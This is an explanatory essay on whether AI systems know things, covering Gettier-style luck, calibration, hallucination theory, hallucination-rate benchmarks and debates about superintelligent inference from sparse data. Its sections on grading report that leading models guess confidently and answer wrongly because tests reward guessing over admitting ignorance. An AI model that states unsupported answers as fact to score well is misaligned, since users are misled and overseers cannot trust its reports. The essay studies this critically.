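Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge requires not just skill but intellectual virtue, which involves aiming at the truth. It is unclear whether an AI system aims at anything in this sense. A system that learned to give whatever answers people like would be unlikely to meet this requirement, even if people usually liked true answers.

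### Why the repairs keep failing, and knowledge as basic

Zagzebski also explained in 1994 why so many repairs to the traditional account fail. Take any account that adds some condition X to truth, belief and justification, where a false belief can also meet X. She gives a recipe for producing a counterexample:

1. Describe a justified belief that meets X but is false.
2. Change the story so that the belief is true by luck, and leave everything else alone.

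A developer might say that an AI system knows an answer if the answer is true and justified and another system has confirmed it. But the second system could confirm a false answer, perhaps because both systems read the same ferry timetable page after it had stopped updating. If the ferry happens to leave at the listed time anyway, the answer meets all three conditions and still isn't knowledge. Ten more checks would make such cases rarer, but wouldn't eliminate them if a false answer could pass all of them.

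The recipe doesn't work against safety, because a false belief can't be safe. A few philosophers avoid the recipe instead by holding that a false belief is never justified.

Williamson thinks the search is a mistake. He treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other things, including evidence, which he takes to be everything a person knows. He still holds that knowledge requires safety, but warns that people may have to decide whether someone knows something before they can decide whether her belief was safe. He can agree that the system doesn't know when the ferry leaves, because it would have gone wrong in a very similar case. But his account doesn't give engineers a procedure for sorting a system's answers into knowledge and luck.

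### Measuring safety by repetition

Nobody can visit other possible worlds, but researchers can run an AI system again under slightly different conditions. To estimate how safe an answer is, they could:

- repeat the question in separate conversations, since models usually choose their words partly at random;
- reword it without changing its meaning;
- alter a detail so that the right answer changes;
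- alter what the system finds when it looks something up.

They would then count the false answers, ignoring any occasions when the system gave no answer.

Repeating and rewording the question would not reveal that the system is right by luck in the ferry case. However the visitor asks, the page will show 21:40 tonight and the system will be right. To find that out, the researchers would have to ask about another evening or give the system a page with a different time on it.

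A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A system that errs once in ten answers still has about a 19% chance of answering 16 questions in a row correctly (0.9 to the power of 16). Even a system that errs once in a hundred has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) carried out a large test of this kind at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout. The variants test the same skill, but the right answer may differ. They asked each model every question six times and used the results to calculate how often it would make no mistakes if it answered all four questions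 in a family four times each.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires a correct answer on all 16 tries, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

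If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it only about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers. It did much better because its answers to any given question were nearly always all right or all wrong. Repeating a question therefore reveals little about this model compared with changing it. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

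When a model gets a question right on four tries out of six, its correct answers are plainly unsafe. It is less clear whether its correct answers are safe when it always gets one question right and always gets a close variant wrong. Most of the failures of the top 12 models were close to this pattern. In 61% to 85% of the families where they made any mistake, they got only one of the four questions wrong. The answers to the other three could still be safe under Sosa's condition, but they might not be under Williamson's, because the model gets a similar question wrong by what may be a similar method.

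Much depends on whether the method really is similar. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model missed a detail the researchers had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. If a model would give the textbook answer to a riddle whatever its details, its correct answer to the original riddle is partly luck too.

The exam differs from a measure of safety in three ways. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during writing, so the exam concentrates on weak spots and doesn't sample the ordinary situations around a question. (Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not chosen to defeat those models in particular.) They also count a refusal as a failure, although a refusal can't make a belief unsafe. Counting refusals and cut-off responses as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's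 score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The models couldn't use search tools, so the exam can't detect an answer that depends on a page that happens to be right.

The results also don't show that people are more consistent. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and did not see the variants.

### What researchers mean by "know"

Many researchers have used a much weaker standard for knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining Knowledge* that studies often credited a model with knowing a fact if it could fill in a blank, as in "The capital of Germany is ___". A model can pass this test and still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Some studies of how to edit a model's facts used a single correct completion to decide what the model knew beforehand, but tested several wordings to decide whether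 an edit had worked.

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. They also asked 105 people whether they agreed with a plain statement of each definition. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a proposition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
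|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The proposition is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The proposition is true, the model believes it, and people can at least partly trace its grounds | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The model's "knowledge bank" contains the proposition | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
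| Virtue | The proposition is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief definition for the proposition and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

When asked whether the language models of 2024 knew anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups said such models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). There were only about 38 computer scientists, so a few people could have changed their percentages noticeably.

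To show that the definitions can give different results, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3, a small model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals. It said yes and gave sound reasons when asked to explain, but it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model had a justified true belief that platypuses are mammals, but did not meet the true-belief definition of knowledge because it contradicted itself.

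This seems harsh, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation that allows for exceptions, and many people who know what a platypus is would still say it. The true-belief definition is also too demanding as stated, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic doesn't believe every theorem that follows from them.

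The survey is also weak evidence about Williamson's view. The definition in the table doesn't mention truth, so a model's "knowledge bank" could contain falsehoods, but Williamson holds that only truths can be known. Fierro and colleagues also credit the justified-true-belief account to Nozick, who is better known for replacing justification with sensitivity. None of their five definitions includes an explicit safety condition, and the ferry answer would satisfy the definition based on justified true belief.

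### Instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed in the Journal of Neuroscience in January 2026 that language models can have their own kind of knowledge. A model has this "instrumental knowledge" if it has a true instrumental belief produced by a reliable process. This resembles the traditional account of knowledge, but it replaces justification with a reliable process and requires a less demanding kind of belief.

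The ferry answer would probably qualify as instrumental knowledge, since the company's page is nearly always right. Henry's belief about the barn would pass a similar test, because his eyesight is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Henry's case as a reason to doubt that reliability can solve Gettier's problem. The problem matters less if instrumental knowledge is only meant to identify answers that people can generally use, because a visitor choosing between two systems will care more about how often each is right than about whether one correct answer was lucky.

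A common worry is that such concepts of knowledge require too little. A good thermometer also gives true readings by a reliable process, but few people think it knows the temperature. Whether this worry applies depends on what an instrumental belief requires beyond a correct output. Fred Dretske defended an undemanding concept of knowledge, arguing that frogs, rats and dogs know things without being able to justify them. He asked what an animal would gain from justification if it already inherits a reliable way of forming beliefs and acts on those beliefs.

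In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to an earlier version of the idea, which Paul developed with Ilker Yildirim in 2024. They argue that it treats language models as agents when they are only models. A weather model may produce excellent forecasts, but people usually say that the forecaster, not the model, knows it will rain. This comparison is less convincing for AI systems that look things up and act on the results, though whether that makes them agents in the relevant sense is part of the dispute.

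Paul also assumes that language models lack world models, which are internal representations whose structure matches what they represent. Other researchers dispute this. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a wider disagreement between those who credit these systems with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. If some systems do have world models, the case for giving their knowledge a separate name is weaker.

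## Whether a system can tell what it knows from what it does not

Suppose a museum asks an AI system for the birth years of 100 little-known painters. The system gives a year for each painter, each with a stated confidence of 80%. The museum then checks the years against parish registers and finds that 60 are right.

The 60 correct years are of limited use, because without the registers the museum couldn't have told them from the other 40. The system's confidence was also a misleading guide to how many mistakes to expect.

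### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 60%. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. The museum's system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this gap, because if each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, the number of correct years would nearly always fall between 70 and 90.

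A system that gets 95 of 100 years right but claims only 60% confidence in each is accurate but badly calibrated. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a system is helpful, either. If the museum's system had claimed 60% confidence for every painter, its calibration would have been perfect, but the museum still wouldn't have known which years to print. To be useful for this, the system must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. Suppose it gave 60 of the years at 90% confidence and got 54 right, and gave the other 40 at 15% and got six right. Its accuracy would still be 60%, but the museum could print the 60 confident years and look up the rest.

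The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. If p is the confidence in an answer, and c is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the average of

(p − c)²

Lower scores are better. The system that claimed 80% for everything scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. It would have scored 0.25 by claiming 50% each time, 0.24 by claiming 60%, and about 0.11 with the mixture of 90% and 15%.

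The score rewards honest confidence. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the system reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on the report, so the system minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q. Some natural-looking alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and c, a system with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it reported 60% and 0.40 if it reported 100%.

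Good calibration doesn't help a reader who never sees the model's confidence. *The Polite Liar* describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers, gets 35 right, and words every one as "The answer is X". The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user who takes its sentences at face value will be wrong 30% of the time. The paper recommends that a model state an answer plainly only when its confidence is above 90%, and openly express doubt when it is below 60%.

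### Whether models can predict their own mistakes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of whether language models can predict their own correctness. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because the model was biased against choosing it.

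The researchers then had models write their own answers and estimate the probability that each was true. Without examples to follow, the models gave poorly calibrated estimates, usually close to 50%. Examples improved these estimates, and on short questions so did showing a model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

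Finally, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answers would be right. If 20 of a model's 30 answers to a trivia question were right, it was trained to predict about 67% for that question. When a new trivia question the largest model could usually answer was compared with one it couldn't, the model gave the first a higher prediction about 86% of the time. This fell to 61% when the task was completing stories, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also responded to evidence. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%, but this rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

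Such predictions may depend more on how obscure the question is than on what the model knows, since anyone can guess that rodeo halls of fame are an obscure subject. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models trained on different text and compared their predictions on questions that only one of them got right. On average, each model predicted a 46% to 48% chance of success on the questions that only it got right, and about 41% on those that only the other did. The models therefore had a little information about their own knowledge, beyond how hard the question was in general.

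### What later training does to calibration

Language models often become less well calibrated during later training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often things occur in text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for what it outputs. Suppose a model correctly gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B a 40% chance. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes its probability of writing "A" towards 100%, and that probability stops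 measuring how likely A is to be correct.

A badly calibrated model may still contain information about how likely its answers are to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that flattening all their probabilities by the same factor largely fixed this on three sets of questions. The adjustment turns a 99% to 1% split into roughly 86% to 14%. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment could repair.

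Asking a model what it knows can give a different result from reading its probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. On another question, it admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its replies agree in both cases. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that a model's answers can conflict with its claims about what it knows, but not how often this happens.

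### Why clean text still produces errors

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. An obvious explanation is that the training text contains falsehoods, and models do repeat some of these. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the text were true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pre-trained model gives every plausible sentence a probability.
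2. Anyone can therefore use it to sort sentences, by counting those above some cut-off as valid and the rest as errors.
3. Test this sorter on an even mix of true sentences and random errors. It will do well where the truth follows a pattern, as in spelling, and badly where it doesn't, as with birthdays.
4. A model that sorts badly must also write errors, because writing a valid sentence involves telling it apart from all the invalid ones.

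The exact result is that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

For birthdays, the middle term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to sentences above the cut-off and those sentences' share of the training text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty. So a model that never errs on patternless facts, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, must be badly calibrated in this sense.

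Good calibration can lead to errors. If the training text never gives a painter's birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 days, which is perfectly calibrated. If it then writes one of those days, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It gives a day because people who write about birthdays usually do.

How often this happens depends on how many facts the text mentions exactly once. A model could memorise these facts, but their number indicates how much the text has left out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species in the net, there is about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up in future will be missing from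 it, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the text repeats them many times.

Some errors have other causes. The language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts, although counting letters follows a simple rule. Models receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

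### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when it doesn't know will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance, even if each guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

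*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from a test called SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

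Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A system whose chance of being right is p expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is more than zero when

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. So answering improves the expected score only when the system's confidence exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points sets it at 75%, and 9 points sets it at 90%. If the museum thinks one wrong date in its catalogue cancels out the benefit of three right ones, it should want only dates that are more than 75% likely to be correct.

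Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the penalty, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. In the 2026 article, they tested this with four leading 2025 models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They added a check in which a model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the check lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about rankings would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions.

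At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With a penalty of 9 points, a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

### Objections to the explanation

The theorem applies to pre-trained models and doesn't limit what a finished system can do. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a reliable database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues make this point, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The result about facts that appear once also assumes that a fact can't be worked out from other facts. That is a reasonable assumption for a birthday, but not for a theorem or the purity of a chemical sample.

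Another objection, noted in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth. In that version, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version improves on this by letting "valid" mean true, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it can't explain a mistake that every book repeats.

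The claim about grading is less certain than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing those tests cause. *The Polite Liar* instead attributes it to the people who rate answers during training and prefer confident, complete ones. Both explanations could be true, and they call for different remedies, since changing the tests wouldn't change the raters. Incentives alone also don't easily explain the negative scores, because the models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and still answered too often. They may have been following a habit from training, or they may have been unable to tell which answers were doubtful, in which case a better grading scheme would help only if developers used it to train them.

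Stated penalties also have a practical limit because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be. A useful system therefore has to judge for itself that a wrong load limit for a lift matters more than a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for.

### How often leading models guess

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 1 for each wrong one. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every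 question would have come fourth.

The test also produces a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting can make a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

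It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Imagine two systems that each face 1,000 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 300 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 |
| No answer | 40 | 560 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | about 6% | about 32% |

System A has three times the hallucination rate of System B, but a user has much better reason to believe an answer from System A. System B is better only at declining to answer when it doesn't have the right answer.

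Something similar happens with real models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions answered correctly and an overall score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% or so of questions it didn't get right, must therefore be near 57%. The best score a year earlier was 4.8, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so progress has been greater than the scores suggest. Rates of guessing have also changed quickly. GPT-6 Astra lowered OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51%, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, but that was on the older set of questions and isn't directly comparable with Claude Fable 5.2's rate.

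The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions at 95% confidence and gets 950 right. It is perfectly calibrated and had good reason to answer every time, but its hallucination rate is 100% because all 50 of its failures are wrong answers. "Guessing" is therefore a loose description of what the rate counts, because some wrong answers are mistakes made with good grounds for confidence. To separate these mistakes from guesses, examiners would have to record the system's confidence in each answer.

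### Whether knowing requires knowing that one knows

Some philosophers accept the KK principle, according to which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. By that standard, the museum's system knows a date only if it also knows that it knows the date. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended a version of the principle in 1962. Reliabilists can easily reject it, since a system could recall dates reliably without having a reliable way to tell how good its recall is.

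Timothy Williamson gave a more general argument against the principle in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His example is a man judging the height of a distant tree, but the argument applies equally to an AI system judging the size of a crowd from a blurred photograph. Suppose there are 600 people in the photograph.

1. The system knows that there are not exactly 100 people.
2. By the KK principle, it knows that it knows this.
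3. It also knows that its eye for crowds is rough. In particular, it knows that if there were exactly 101 people, it would not know that there weren't 100.
4. From steps 2 and 3 it can deduce that there are not exactly 101 people, so it knows this too.
5. Repeating the reasoning 499 more times, it comes to know that there are not exactly 600 people.

But there are 600 people, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false. The system can know that there aren't 100 people without being in a position to know that it knows.

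One reply is that knowledge may be lost over 500 deductions, because their tiny risks of error add up. Another is to reject step 3, either because the system can at some point tell a crowd from one with a single extra person, or because it doesn't know how imprecise its own judgment is. The second explanation is quite believable for a language model, given the evidence on overconfidence. But it protects the principle only for systems that don't know their limits, and it would be odd if learning those limits made a system violate the principle.

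Without the KK principle, a system can be right but unsure and still know, depending on what it is unsure of. Suppose the museum's system correctly gives 1702 as a painter's year of birth, but with only 55% confidence. On the traditional account it probably doesn't know the date, because it hasn't settled on an answer and so lacks the outright belief that knowledge requires. Now suppose it gives 1702 on every attempt, and its recall of such dates is right 95% of the time, but it says no when asked whether it knows the year. It may well know the date and be wrong about whether it knows it, though anyone who accepts the KK principle has to say that it doesn't know the date, however good its recall. The model that named lignite and then claimed ignorance could be a similar case, but a single example can't show that its recall was reliable.

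Even if knowing doesn't require knowing that one knows, a system has practical reasons to estimate its reliability. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges what it knows may use a search tool when it doesn't need to and fail to use one when it does. The museum's system wastes a few seconds if it is right but unsure and looks up 1702, but if it is sure of a wrong date, it doesn't look, and the error goes into the catalogue.

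## How much could be worked out from limited evidence

An AI system that has no record of a fact may still be able to narrow down the possibilities. For example, if a painter signed and dated a portrait in 1725, he wasn't born in 1724. People disagree about how far a superintelligence could take this kind of inference, and one long-running argument is about whether it could work out the laws of physics from a few frames of video.

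### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that an advanced AI system could work out a great deal from limited evidence is *That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. It is set in a world where one person in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. If "brighter" stands for 1 and "dimmer" for 0, the changes form a stream of bits.

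People soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and that the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, or 512 groups. They infer that the stream is a picture with 512 cells in each row. The signal from the stars stops after about seven weeks and 256 rows. The full picture is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs.

The scientists then spend ten years on the picture. To avoid theories that only fit the data they were built on, they show talented students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two theories survive. In one, the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, and in the other it shows a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. When a second picture arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. A third picture shows how the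 objects' motion is changing and forces a major revision. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of video showing a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He adds that it might guess relativity from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

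### Bits of evidence

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can support only so much inference. The limit he gives is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that those predicting a 1 have a total probability of q. There is a chance q of seeing a 1, which eliminates 1 − q of the probability, and a chance 1 − q of seeing a 0, which eliminates q. The expected loss is

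q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This average is largest when q is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. When q is 0.9, it is 0.18. A surprising bit can eliminate far more than half of the probability. If q is 0.01, a 1 eliminates 99% of it, but a 1 turns up only one time in a hundred.

Twenty ideal bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. In principle, the 4,194,304 bits of the first picture could pick out one from a set so large that writing its size would take more than 1.2 million digits. The number of bits does limit what a superintelligence could learn from a picture, but the limit is so high that it hardly restricts it.

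Most data is far from ideal, though. As Yudkowsky also points out, a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Bits can also measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Evidence that is twice as likely under the first hypothesis is worth one bit, evidence that is four times as likely is worth two, and so on. In the earlier factory example, a positive test was 20 times more likely for a contaminated batch than for a clean one, so it was worth about 4.3 bits. Because only 1% of batches were contaminated, the contamination hypothesis started about 6.6 bits behind. One positive test was therefore not enough to make contamination more likely than not, but two independent ones were.

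### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the best possible use of data is Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It is an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. In outline:

1. Treat every computer program that outputs a stream of bits as a hypothesis about the source of the data.
2. Give each program a prior of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit of length halves the prior.
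3. As data arrives, discard the programs whose output doesn't match it.
4. To predict the next bit, compare the total prior of the remaining programs that output a 1 with the total for those that output a 0.

For theories that give only probabilities, step 3 must use Bayes' rule instead of elimination. No computer could carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce its next bit. The programs' lengths depend on the choice of programming language.

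If theory A takes 300 more bits to state than theory B, its prior is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power 300, which is roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. To become as probable as B, A needs evidence that favours it by the same factor.

The amount of data matters less than whether the theories disagree about it. If A correctly predicts every bit of the data while B treats each one as a coin toss, A gains one bit of evidence each time and catches up after 300. At one bit per second, the speed of Yudkowsky's stars, that takes five minutes. But if A and B give the same probability to everything the system sees, A never catches up, even after a million years of data.

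### Gravity between two apples

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues against the webcam claim. He takes it to mean that a system would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and would rate relativity as fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

He grants that the system would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, and some disappear at one side while new ones appear at the other. That suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. But additional frames soon add less, because the system could predict most of frame 21 from the first 20. A 400-megapixel camera likewise records almost nothing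 with its lens cap on.

Titotal's main objection is that the video contains no visible trace of the law. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where G is a constant, about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, and r is the distance between the masses. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the force is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

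Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (Titotal's figure is ten times too small, but the correct acceleration is still far too small to see.) If a webcam takes 30 frames a second, the third frame comes a fifteenth of a second after the first. By then, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres, and the other apple's gravity has moved it sideways by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

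By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the other apple's gravitational pull. Longer videos might not help, because two apples side by side also alter the flow of air, which could push them together slightly. A system that didn't know about wind couldn't separate this effect from gravity. Data good enough to measure the attraction between masses has to be collected deliberately. When Henry Cavendish measured it in the eighteenth century, he used a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

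Many other theories fit the three frames. The camera could be in a spaceship accelerating upwards, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Two apples that fall side by side without approaching each other even look like evidence against it. The system also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, since the apple's distance from the centre of the Earth hardly changes as it falls.

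Evidence that separates Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder to get. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a hundredth of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. They therefore give practically the same probability to every pixel of the video, so it provides almost no evidence for either theory over the other.

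### Whether relativity is the simpler theory

If the data can't separate two theories, a Bayesian's preference depends on the priors. Several commenters on titotal's article thought this helped Yudkowsky's case. One pointed out that Einstein's theory also implies Newton's law, to a very good approximation, for ordinary objects. Even a system that had discovered Newton's law would have no evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's, and it might find Einstein's at least as simple.

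Titotal replied that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The commenter answered that this confuses a simple theory with one that is easy to compute. For example, physicists can write a short equation for the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but have no general method for solving it.

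The distinction is sound, but it helps relativity less than it seems to. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise a slow program, but it counts every instruction needed to output the data, including those for solving the equations. Titotal also conceded that relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but a system that has seen only three frames doesn't have that knowledge.

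Another commenter noted that a program that uses the laws of physics to reproduce the video must also specify that there is a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them. These "bridge rules", which connect the laws to the pixels, are probably much longer than the laws. Suppose that the laws take 500 bits, the bridge rules take 100,000, and a crude program that moves a red patch down the screen takes 2,000. The crude program is then 98,500 bits shorter, which gives it an initial advantage.

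It would lose that lead if the video went on to show pouring water, bouncing balls and moving shadows. Each would require new instructions in the crude program, while the same few laws would cover all of them. A minute of varied video could therefore be worth more than a year of falling apples. (Titotal's own pictures came from computer graphics, so no real gravity had shaped them at all.)

### Considering a theory and deducing it

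Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would consider relativity. This is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, which assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives. The claim is interesting only if the superintelligence would give relativity a substantial probability, or if a real system, which can't list every hypothesis, would think of it.

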